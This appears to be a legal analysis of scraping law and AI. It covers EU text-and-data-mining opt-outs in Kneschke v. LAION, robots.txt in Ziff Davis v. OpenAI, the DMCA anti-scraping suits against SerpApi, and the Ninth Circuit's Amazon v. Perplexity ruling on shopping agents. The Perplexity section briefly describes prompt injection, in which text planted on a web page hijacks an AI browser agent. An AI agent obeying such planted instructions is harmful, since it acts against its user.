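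They found support in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of general-purpose models to identify reservations, including through "state-of-the-art technologies." In their view, these plainly include AI programs that can understand written text. They also thought it one-sided to accept only the format easiest for miners, because the directive is meant to make reserving rights simple too.

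Critics called this circular, because a developer that needs AI to find out whether mining is allowed must mine the page to do so. The judges answered that copyright restricts copying, not analysis, and that a crawler checking for a reservation might make only fleeting copies, which a different exception allows. This is convincing for a terms page that a crawler reads and discards, but less so for a company that downloads a whole site first and looks for reservations later.

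On December 10, 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court also ruled against Kneschke on appeal, but it disagreed with the lower court about the clause. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), LAION could rely on the general mining exception as well as the research one because the reservation did not have the form the law requires.

CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that the appeal judges read the clause's general ban on automated processing as covering LAION's download, which was made to match pictures with text. But a machine would have had to interpret the clause to work that out, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that, in the court's view, software could not do so in 2021. It was not enough that the clause was in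 the site's source code, which any crawler could download.

*LAION Round 2* (2025), by the digital-policy group Open Future, summarizes the test as requiring a reservation to be "machine-actionable," meaning that software can interpret it well enough to leave out the reserved content without human help. Kneschke had the burden of proof, and according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of an announcement by Germany's highest civil court, he had not shown that machines could read the clause when LAION downloaded his picture.

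LAION already had software that could check whether a caption matched a picture, but deciding whether a paragraph of legal English prohibits data mining is a different task. General-purpose chatbots that can do it reliably became widely available only later. The appeal court's result is therefore reasonable for 2021, but it gives developers little guidance on copying done today. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion on identical facts from 2025.

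Checking terms would also take little compute. Lawenda's crawl of five countries reached about 3.4 million sites. If each had a terms page of 5,000 tokens, a language model would have to read about 17 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. A developer with the resources to train a model could do this, though it would have to repeat the check as terms change.

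Accuracy is a better objection than cost. LAION told the appeal court that software must be able to find, understand and correctly classify a reservation without any risk of misreading it. Neither language models nor lawyers meet that standard for every badly drafted clause. A clause that names text and data mining and AI training leaves much less room for error than the one on the photo agency's site. Many rightholders still use prose. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026) records that GEMA, the German music-rights society, put its reservation in its website's imprint, the page that identifies the site's operator.

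Courts elsewhere in Europe have also differed, in two cases that were not about AI training. Open Future reports that in 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, but did not insist on a single standard. In October 2025 a Danish commercial court accepted a scraping ban stated in a policy on a public web page, which comes close to treating anything online as machine-readable.

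Even a valid reservation has limited effect on existing collections. The directive lets miners keep their copies for as long as the mining requires, and a reservation added in 2026 does not make a copy lawfully made in 2021 an infringement.

### Questions for the EU's highest court

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal in September 2026. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported afterwards that the court was poised to refer the dispute, including the question of machine-readable opt-outs, to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The German court is due to announce its decision on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would probably delay a final answer by more than a year, but that answer would apply throughout the EU.

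In another case, now before the Court of Justice, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, recommended that they decline to answer the two questions about training. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers.

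Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, considers that training involves copying protected works, and his analysis favours treating that copying as text and data mining, though he describes some of his views as provisional. If the judges agree, reservations of rights will matter a great deal, because an owner who has not made one could not object to training on lawfully accessible works.

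Gemini also retrieves articles while answering a question, and on this point Szpunar was less favourable to Google. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways, EU court adviser says* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a chatbot's provider could infringe publishers' rights by scraping past a paywall or by giving answers that let readers skip the article. Facts remain free to use. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

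### What AI developers must do now

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including reservations under Article 4. For models already on the market by August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. According to a recital, the duty applies wherever the training took place. A developer that trains in the United States could therefore have to respect a German newspaper's reservation in order to sell its model in Germany, even if European copyright law did not apply to the training itself.

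If a developer ignores a valid reservation, the owner can sue for infringement, and the European Commission can separately fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* points out. This power took effect in August 2026. A fine would not compensate the publisher, but an investigation could give a small site some protection without the expense of a lawsuit.

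Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template includes a list of the most heavily scraped domain names, which could spare publishers some of the trouble Reddit has had in showing where Anthropic obtained its posts. Sites far down the ranking would not appear, and the summary does not identify the pages a crawler copied.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to circumvent paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl, to exclude sites known for piracy, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give rightholders a way to complain.

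They also promise to follow robots.txt and other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that rightholders widely use. This wording fits coded signals much better than a sentence in a site's terms. But the code does not limit the ways copyright law lets owners reserve their rights. A signatory could follow every listed protocol and still infringe if a court decided that a language model could have read the terms.

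In December 2025 the Commission was consulting on a list of generally agreed protocols for developers to follow. A list would make compliance easier to check and give small publishers a safe choice of format. It could not settle the disagreement between the Hamburg courts, because judges would still have to decide whether a reservation in some other form is machine-readable.

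## When robots.txt, terms and other signals disagree: Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

EU copyright law gives legal force to a publisher's machine-readable reservation of rights. US law has no such rule, so an American publisher that wants to rely on robots.txt must use it to support an existing type of legal claim. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI under the federal ban on circumventing technical measures. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, copied its articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim because a crawler that ignores robots.txt doesn't bypass a technical barrier.

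### What a site can put in robots.txt

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) lists five common robots.txt fields. Besides "user-agent" and "disallow," there are "allow" for pages a crawler may visit, "crawl-delay" for a minimum wait between requests, and "sitemap" for an overview of the site. Many sites use crawl-delay, though it is not part of the official protocol.

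All five fields concern visits, so an owner cannot use them to state what a company may do with a page after downloading it, or what the company would have to pay. A publisher that wants its articles in search results but not in training data therefore has to admit some crawlers by name and exclude others. This works only if the publisher knows the names and each company uses separate crawlers for search and training. Google offers a partial workaround. A site can exclude "Google-Extended," a name that no crawler uses, to keep its pages out of Gemini's training data while staying in Google's search results.

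A compliant crawler fetches robots.txt first, checks each address against the rules and requests only the pages they allow. The crawler's own software does this checking, so if the operator leaves it out, the site's server sends every requested page as usual.

### Why ignoring the file was not circumvention

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work only if it ordinarily requires visitors to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password qualifies because the visitor has to supply it. Ziff Davis does not usually put its articles behind a paywall, so it relied on robots.txt.

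Judge Sidney Stein gave two independent reasons for dismissing Ziff Davis's circumvention claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). First, robots.txt does not control access, because a crawler can reach an excluded page just by disregarding the request. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Second, even if the file did control access, OpenAI had not circumvented it. Circumvention means disabling a control, for example by decrypting a file or breaking into a computer, and Ziff Davis had alleged only that OpenAI disregarded an instruction.

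Ziff Davis cited *Healthcare Advocates*, a 2007 Pennsylvania case in which a court accepted robots.txt as an access control. That case concerned the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which would not show users a page that the site's robots.txt excluded, so users could not reach the page by ignoring the file. Stein thought these facts were unique, and the Pennsylvania court had itself warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general. But the case shows that the file can become part of a real barrier when a server enforces it.

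Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations that OpenAI had publicly encouraged site owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, that its employees later found that obeying the files hindered their work, and that the company reconfigured the crawler to bypass them. Stein refused on December 18 because, even with these allegations, the file would stop a crawler only if the crawler's maker chose to obey it.

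Those allegations might matter more under a different law. In *Reddit v. Anthropic*, Judge Thompson thought Anthropic's allegedly false statement that it obeyed robots.txt helped take Reddit's unfair competition claim outside copyright. A company that publicly promises to follow robots.txt and then doesn't may face more legal risk for breaking the promise than for ignoring the file.

Stein's ruling is also narrow because Ziff Davis brought nine claims, including copyright infringement, but none for breach of contract or trespass. He therefore did not have to decide whether robots.txt matters to either. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a search of a large case database found only 17 decisions that mentioned the file or robot exclusion. The post concludes that nobody yet knows whether the instructions are legally effective. It adds that the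 ruling casts "a little doubt" on treating robots.txt as one of the gates that the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren*, and that any scraper would cite the ruling.

### Barriers that turn bots away

SerpApi sells automated access to Google's search results. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which challenges visitors it does not recognize by sending their browsers a small program to run. An ordinary browser runs it and returns the answer without the user noticing. Most bots cannot, so Google blocks them. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, Google alleges that SerpApi disguised its bots as people's browsers and passed one solved challenge on to machines that had never solved it.

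Reddit and Google each sued SerpApi under the DMCA. Reddit sued because SerpApi's results included posts by Reddit users. In its original complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other scrapers had opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also sued Perplexity, an AI search company that was a SerpApi customer.

On July 31, 2026, the federal trial court in Manhattan let Reddit's main claims proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that a system that lets people through cannot control access. As Loeb & Loeb recount, the court compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's front door for residents but not for visitors. It also found that Reddit had plausibly given Google authority to protect the posts, through the rights users grant in the User Agreement and the restrictions in Reddit's contract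 with Google. Reddit did not have to show that anyone had specifically approved SearchGuard.

Google did worse in California, although SerpApi had allegedly got around SearchGuard, Google's barrier against scraping. On July 20 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claims over ordinary search results, because Google had not alleged that lists of links and snippets were copyrighted works. She let Google try again over licensed material, such as the pictures in the information boxes beside the results, if it could show that the owners had authorized SearchGuard. Google then cited four sources of permission, including its Reddit licence and its privacy policy. She rejected all four on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

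*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) points out that the judge did not rule that the scraping was lawful. She gave Google until November 30 to amend its complaint, and she had accepted that disguising bots as human visitors can be circumvention.

The two courts therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether Reddit's arrangement with Google gave SearchGuard the copyright owners' authority. They differed partly because Reddit could plead both its contract with Google and its agreement with the users who own the posts, while Google had to show permission from people with whom it had no direct contract over those posts. The New York court also required less, accepting a broad authorization. No appeals court has yet resolved the conflict. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured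 data licensing* advises businesses to write down who may protect their data and how.

A newspaper that ran a similar system on its own site would avoid both of Google's difficulties, because it owns the articles and needs nobody else's authority. It could not use the DMCA to protect bare facts such as share prices. The same system would not necessarily support a CFAA claim. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit looked at whether the information was open to the public, and in *Meta v. Bright Data* Judge Chen refused to treat a CAPTCHA like a password. The DMCA test is instead whether a visitor has to go through some process to get in.

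The DMCA can also yield more money, because a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss. SerpApi calculated that the minimum award for its queries, as counted by Google, would total $7.06 trillion. The 100,000 visits that Reddit alleges Anthropic made would bring at least $20 million if each had bypassed a qualifying barrier, although serving them probably cost Reddit almost nothing.

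### How often the signals conflict

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study though now dated, audited about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in three widely used training collections, and tracked their robots.txt files and terms over time. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text covered by robots.txt rules against AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5% across the collections, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted crawling of much more text, about 45% in one collection, C4. A developer that followed only robots.txt would have respected a small part of what the sites' owners had asked for.

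*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 4.8 million English entries with working links from CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion links to captioned images. Two people read and coded the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which accounted for about 45% of the sample.

About 60% of the images from those 50 domains came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping, but only 3.2% came from sites whose terms also mentioned AI. These figures are hard to interpret because CommonPool records where an image file is stored, not the page on which it appeared. Nearly half of these images were stored on delivery networks or hosting services, whose terms may have nothing to do with what the photographer or publisher wanted.

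Sites' robots.txt files barred GPTBot completely from 538,431 of the same images, but barred all crawlers from only 18,595. CommonPool contains links, so anyone training on it has to download the pictures, and the usual software does not identify itself as GPTBot or any other AI crawler. A site that banned every AI company by name would therefore still send its pictures to a developer downloading from the list. Some sites had also excluded Common Crawl, whose archive supplied the links, probably after it had already copied their pages. But the links still lead downloaders to those sites.

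*ScrapeBench* found the same mismatch between terms and robots.txt on most of the sites whose terms forbade scraping.

Even when robots.txt is clear, crawlers may not obey it. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues tested four versions of the file on a busy website belonging to their university, using each for two weeks. The first imposed almost no limits, the second asked for 30 seconds between requests, the third confined most bots to one section, and the last excluded most bots entirely. Eight bots, mainly from search engines, were exempt from the last two. On average, 62% of bots' behaviour complied with the delay, 31% with the limit to one section and 26% with the total ban.

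For the total ban, the measure was the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to fetch.

| Bot | Operator | Had promised to obey robots.txt | Compliance with the total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
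| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | Anyone running a browser by software | Unknown | 1% |

GPTBot's perfect score does not refute Ziff Davis, which complained about different sites and alleged that OpenAI had changed the crawler's settings over time. The same bot complied only 30% of the time when robots.txt restricted it to one section. The low scores do not prove that the named companies disobeyed, because a scraper can use another bot's name, and Kim and colleagues found signs of this. The experiment covered one website. For a publisher, the most useful finding is probably that 15 of 47 bots never fetched robots.txt during the total ban, so no wording in it could have affected them.

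### Putting the conditions into the file

Several groups have tried to replace multiple signals with one. Site owners have a commercial reason to want finer control. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it did not. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. But a publisher who sees these numbers may well want to appear in the links and not in the summary, and the five traditional fields give it no way to request that.

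In September 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, published a way for site owners to state in robots.txt how their content may be used. A line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" allows search and refuses AI training. A third setting, "ai-input," covers feeding a page to a model while it answers a question. Cloudflare added the line allowing search and refusing training to the robots.txt files it manages for about 3.8 million domains.

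Cloudflare's text above the line explains the settings in contractual language. It begins, "As a condition of accessing this website, you agree to abide by" the signals that follow. It also declares that any restriction is a reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. Cloudflare thus attempts to create a contract in the United States and a statutory opt-out in Europe.

In early 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which published the robots.txt standard, set up a working group to agree on a short vocabulary for uses of content, including AI training. The group also had to agree on a way to attach a preference about those uses to a site's robots.txt file or to the individual pages its server sends. Its charter does not cover enforcement. The group missed its first deadline, in August 2025, and ended the year with drafts but no standard.

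Proposals for other signals have multiplied. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of robots.txt files on reputable and unreliable websites, cites research finding that few sites had adopted newer signals such as "NoAI." *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new file for consent and payment, describes its predecessors llms.txt and ai.txt as declarations with nothing to back them up. It calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system." As of September 2026, most sites still relied on robots.txt.

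With a finished standard, a developer could no longer say that it had no reliable way to check what a site's owner wanted. The standard would not make the owner's preference binding. The EU's copyright directive can do that, but in the United States the owner would still need a contract, a technical barrier or a copyright claim.

### Is a file for crawlers better notice than a footer link?

In some ways, robots.txt gives better notice than a browsewrap link. A crawler's operator knows the file exists, knows where to find it and has software that fetches it, none of which is true of a grey link at the bottom of a page. The file is also short, and it is addressed to bot operators rather than shoppers, so a court would not need to ask what an ordinary consumer would have noticed.

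Robots.txt also gives earlier notice than the terms in *Register.com* did. Judge Parker objected there that Verio received the terms together with the data, too late to refuse. A crawler that follows the protocol receives robots.txt before it requests any page, like a visitor in Judge Leval's analogy who passes the sign before reaching the apples.

A traditional robots.txt file is still a poor basis for a contract. A line that tells a crawler to stay out of a directory does not propose any terms, and the official standard describes its rules as requests. The file is better evidence for trespass, where the owner must show that the visitor lacked permission but not that it agreed to anything. Under *Hamidi*, the owner would still have to prove harm to its servers.

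Cloudflare's wording solves the first problem because it includes an express request for agreement. But that request is in comment lines, which begin with "#" and which crawlers' software is supposed to skip. The company that runs the crawler can truthfully say that its program discarded the request, much as Cairo said its crawlers could not read terms of use. The short line is not a comment, so it is not discarded, but "ai-train=no" gives no notice that continuing to crawl means accepting a contract.

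A better argument for the site is that Cloudflare's text is the same everywhere, so an engineer who reads it once knows what it says on every site that uses it. Someone who maintains a crawler's robots.txt software has a professional reason to read it, and under *hiQ* that person's knowledge would probably count as the company's. For a large AI developer, actual knowledge may be easier to prove from one widely discussed text than from any single publisher's terms page.

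A developer's knowledge of the condition would not settle whether it agreed, since it could reply, as Verio did, that it knew the condition and rejected it. Leval did not accept that argument, but Verio had received individual letters and came back daily for one firm's data. No court has yet ruled on a condition placed in robots.txt, and a judge who follows Stein in treating the file as a request may be reluctant to find a contract in its comments.

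### One site, four developers

The news site in the earlier example has open recent articles and an archive behind a login. The publisher owns everything it posts. Its terms, linked in the footer, forbid using any content to train AI, but its robots.txt allows every crawler. Subscribers tick a box accepting the terms when they open an account.

An AI developer would argue that the open robots.txt gave it permission, and *Field v. Google*, a 2006 Nevada decision, gives that argument some support. In that case, an author had set his robots.txt to admit all crawlers and had knowingly left out the tag that would have stopped Google from storing copies of his pages. The court found that he had impliedly licensed the copies. But in *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, in 2013, a New York court refused to infer a licence from the absence of a robots.txt ban, because that would have made copyright owners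 responsible for warning copiers away.

Here the publisher's terms address training directly. The two signals are also compatible, because a company can crawl a page for a search index without training on it. The most natural reading is that the publisher allows crawling but forbids one use of what crawlers collect. However, a ban on a use is the kind of term that copyright law is most likely to displace.

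The table gives the likely result for four developers, assuming that the publisher sues in the United States.

| Developer | Signal most likely to bind it | Claim | Support in the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied open pages without knowing the terms | None | Copyright only | Strong |
| Continued after a warning letter | The terms quoted in the letter | Contract | Good on agreement, divided on preemption |
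| Has staff with subscriber accounts | The terms accepted at sign-up, for the archive | Contract | Strong on agreement, weak for open pages |
| Bought a finished scraped dataset | None | Copyright only | Good, with little on AI |

If the developer did not know of the terms, they probably do not bind it. A footer link did not bind the consumer in *Nguyen* or the competitor in *Cvent*, and only an aside by the judge in *Cairo* suggests otherwise. The CFAA does not help the publisher either, at least in the Ninth Circuit, because the pages are public. That leaves a copyright claim, to which the developer would plead fair use. A developer that broke through the login would be in a much worse position, whatever it knew of the terms.

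*Register.com*, *BoardFirst* and *X v. Bright Data* all support holding a company to a site's terms if it keeps using the site after learning of them, so a letter from the publisher can help bind an AI developer. The letter affects only copying done after it arrives, and after *Meta v. Bright Data* the terms must clearly cover visitors without accounts. A robots.txt file that still allows crawling is a weak defence by then, because the publisher has written to the developer individually.

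It is harder to say whether the training ban is enforceable, since *ProCD* suggests that it is and *ML Genius* suggests that it isn't. Stein's ruling also gives a developer in New York some help. He was not persuaded by Ziff Davis's argument that its unjust enrichment claim concerned the use of its articles in AI and not their reproduction. Unlike unjust enrichment, a contract claim involves a promise, but Genius's contract claim still failed. The publisher would also have to prove that the developer trained on its articles, and its server logs would record only visits, which robots.txt allowed.

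The publisher has its best contract claim if an employee subscribes on the developer's behalf and downloads the archive. The employee ticked a box to accept the terms, and courts routinely enforce such agreements. In *hiQ*, the company was held responsible even for what its contractors did through accounts. The developer can still argue that copyright law preempts the claim, but a licence that a customer had to accept is closest to the one in *ProCD*, where the court rejected that argument. The CFAA adds little at first, because the password is valid and the purpose of the visit is irrelevant under *Van Buren*. If the publisher withdraws permission by letter and closes the account, further visits to the archive risk CFAA liability under *Power Ventures*.

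An employee's personal subscription would at most help prove that the developer knew the terms. Even if the developer had a company account, the terms might not restrict logged-out crawling of the open articles, since Meta lost on a similar argument against Bright Data.

A company that buys finished text from a scraper has not visited the site, so, like the finder of the disc in *ProCD*, it has accepted no terms. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported that Perplexity made a similar argument against Reddit, saying that nobody can be liable under the DMCA for merely buying scraped data. The court let the claim proceed because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had specified the searches and run them itself through SerpApi's tool. A developer that bought an existing archive would be in a stronger position than one that ordered pages on demand.

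The buyer still makes its own copies when it trains, so the publisher can sue it for infringement. If the dataset consists of links, as CommonPool does, the buyer has to fetch each item from the original site. Its legal position then depends, like any visitor's, on what it knew and which barriers it got past.

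## AI agents and computer access: Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a person's tasks. Unlike a crawler, which collects content for its operator, an agent visits a site at a user's request and may enter the user's account there. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over an agent that shopped in customers' accounts against Amazon's wishes. In March 2026 a trial judge barred the agent from Amazon's site, reasoning that the customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. In August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because the customers, and probably not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers.

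### How the Assistant shops

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (Smith, 2026), and a digital rights group's brief in the appeal, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (EFF, 2026), explain how it works. For example, a customer who has logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to reorder the coffee she bought last month.

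1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser.
2. Her computer sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers, with her request and any browsing history that might help.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for getting around Amazon's site.
4. Comet follows them in her browser, under her login, and Amazon's servers send the next page to her computer.

The Assistant repeats these steps until it finishes the task. It needs Perplexity's servers to work, but the judges accepted an account in which those servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity also said that Comet stores Amazon passwords only on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

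These visits look to Amazon much like the customer's own. Browsers and bots usually identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show when a customer had turned on the Assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant without blocking the customer.

Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this after the launch. Amazon was at first able to detect and block the Assistant. The companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string to get past the block.

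In a cease-and-desist letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page gives an AI model instructions its user never wrote. In its complaint, Amazon added that its Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, according to a passage quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork.

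Perplexity called the letter a threat to all internet users, and later argued that Amazon wanted to stifle its AI rivals. Amazon launched AI agents of its own in 2025. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Amazon also earns money from advertising and product placement. An agent that goes straight to the requested product gives Amazon fewer chances to sell anything else. This commercial motive doesn't make the security concern false, since the Assistant sends pictures of logged-in pages to another company.

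### The March injunction

Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute on computer access. Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in Northern California, leaned towards Amazon at a hearing but indicated the question was close. On March 9, 2026, she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction.

The judge relied on the rule in *Power Ventures*, under which Facebook could end a company's permission by letter even though the account holders still consented. She wrote that Amazon had strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." She also found that Amazon had met the $5,000 loss requirement because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

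Under this reasoning, a customer may let someone else use her account only until Amazon objects. The short order assumed that Perplexity was the one entering the accounts, a separate requirement under the CFAA that Perplexity had disputed from the start. According to MLex's *Perplexity AI says it never obtained Amazon's data in US case* (2025), Perplexity told the court in November that it never obtained Amazon's private data, and that the login details belonged to Comet's users and never reached Perplexity's servers.

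Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to seek help from the appeals court. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on March 17 that two Ninth Circuit judges had suspended the injunction, so the injunction was in effect only briefly, if at all.

### Who enters Amazon's computers?

On appeal, Perplexity argued that a company "accesses" a computer only by gaining entry to it, and that no Perplexity computer had ever done so. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple is visiting Amazon. Perplexity added that the Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent beyond what its user directed.

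Amazon replied that Safari displays pages while the Assistant decides what to do with them. Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper," and its decisions came from Perplexity's servers. Amazon also cited *Power Ventures*, where the company was held liable even though it had been carrying out its users' wishes.

Both companies made arguments that could be awkward for their own businesses. Perplexity sells the Assistant as capable of acting by itself, but in court it stressed that the software does little without its user. Amazon, which also offers agents, had to argue that the company behind an agent is responsible for which sites it accesses.

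At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity," which then entered Amazon's computers. He said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and its co-signatories, including the browser maker Mozilla, told the judges that when someone visits a website, only the browser communicates with the site's server. They said the Assistant analyses a page that Amazon has already sent to the user's computer, and may pass information about that page to Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the unanimous opinion, quoted this account at length and called it the clearest available.

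He began with the wording of the CFAA, which applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and he wrote that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." He then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon. *Van Buren* describes access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, since it was the user who entered them with the Assistant's help.

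As the court had done in *hiQ*, Smith resolved doubt about the statute in favour of the accused. He was also concerned that if Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers illegally, a customer who asked Comet's Assistant to buy coffee might be guilty of helping it. He thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

The opinion depends much more on whose computer contacted Amazon and whose request started the Assistant than on whether the Assistant is a tool. hiQ's bots were tools too, and nobody doubted that hiQ was accessing LinkedIn through them. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the computer and the request were both the customer's, so Smith did not have to choose between the two factors.

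They could lead to different answers. Suppose a customer asks for "something nice for my mother's birthday." Her browser still sends every request to Amazon, but the AI model on Perplexity's servers chooses the gift, the seller and perhaps the delivery date. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could exercise enough control over the Assistant to gain entry to Amazon's servers, and he did not explain how much control that would take.

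The reasoning is weakest on California's statute, which covers people who cause access as well as those who access a computer themselves, and defines access to include causing input to a computer's functions. Amazon had a plausible argument that Perplexity was causing input, because Perplexity's servers control what the browser does on Amazon's site. Smith accepted that the California definition might be broader, but said the statute still applied to the person accessing the computer or causing access, and that this person was the user. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the broader wording made little difference.

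The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses had said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers who chose to use the Assistant might well blame it instead of Amazon. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Smith concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice."

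### How different was Power Ventures?

*Power Ventures* was Amazon's best precedent, and the two disputes have a lot in common.

| | Power Ventures | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the visits | Moving users' content, plus Power's own promotional messages | Tasks that users request |
| Passwords | Users gave them to Power | Stay on the user's device, according to Perplexity |
| Computer that contacted the site | Power's | The user's |
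| The platform's objections | A letter and a block on Power's IP address | Warnings before and after the launch, a letter, and a block that worked at first |
| The company's response | Got around the block and carried on | Carried on, but disputes that it knowingly evaded the block |
| What the Ninth Circuit decided | Facebook had ended Power's permission | Perplexity probably did not access Amazon |

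Smith wrote that the cases differed in several respects but spelled out only one. The judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. A later court is free to examine a point that an earlier one assumed. But this difference doesn't explain why Power would count as accessing Facebook and Perplexity would not. Smith also conceded that the earlier opinion implied Power had accessed Facebook's servers.

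The third row of the table gives the best explanation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reads the decision this way, noting that Power's own systems caused messages to go out directly on Facebook, while Comet sends everything through the user's machine. IP blocking shows the same difference. Facebook could block Power's IP address because the traffic came from Power, but Comet's traffic comes from customers' homes and offices, so Amazon could block only the customer's address.

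Amazon can reasonably object to drawing the line there. Perplexity's servers receive the page's contents and direct the next step wherever the browser runs, so Amazon's complaint would be much the same if those servers contacted its site directly. A company in Power's position could now move its script into a browser on the user's computer and have a good defence. Smith's opinion does not discuss the warning in *Power Ventures* against "technological gamesmanship."

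The distinction still matters somewhat, because where the browser runs affects who controls it. A customer can watch the Assistant work in her own browser and stop it. If her password stays on her device, Perplexity cannot return to her account after she closes Comet. Power, by contrast, held its users' passwords and had used their accounts to run a promotion of its own. A judge could have relied on those facts to reach the same result without asking which computer sent the request.

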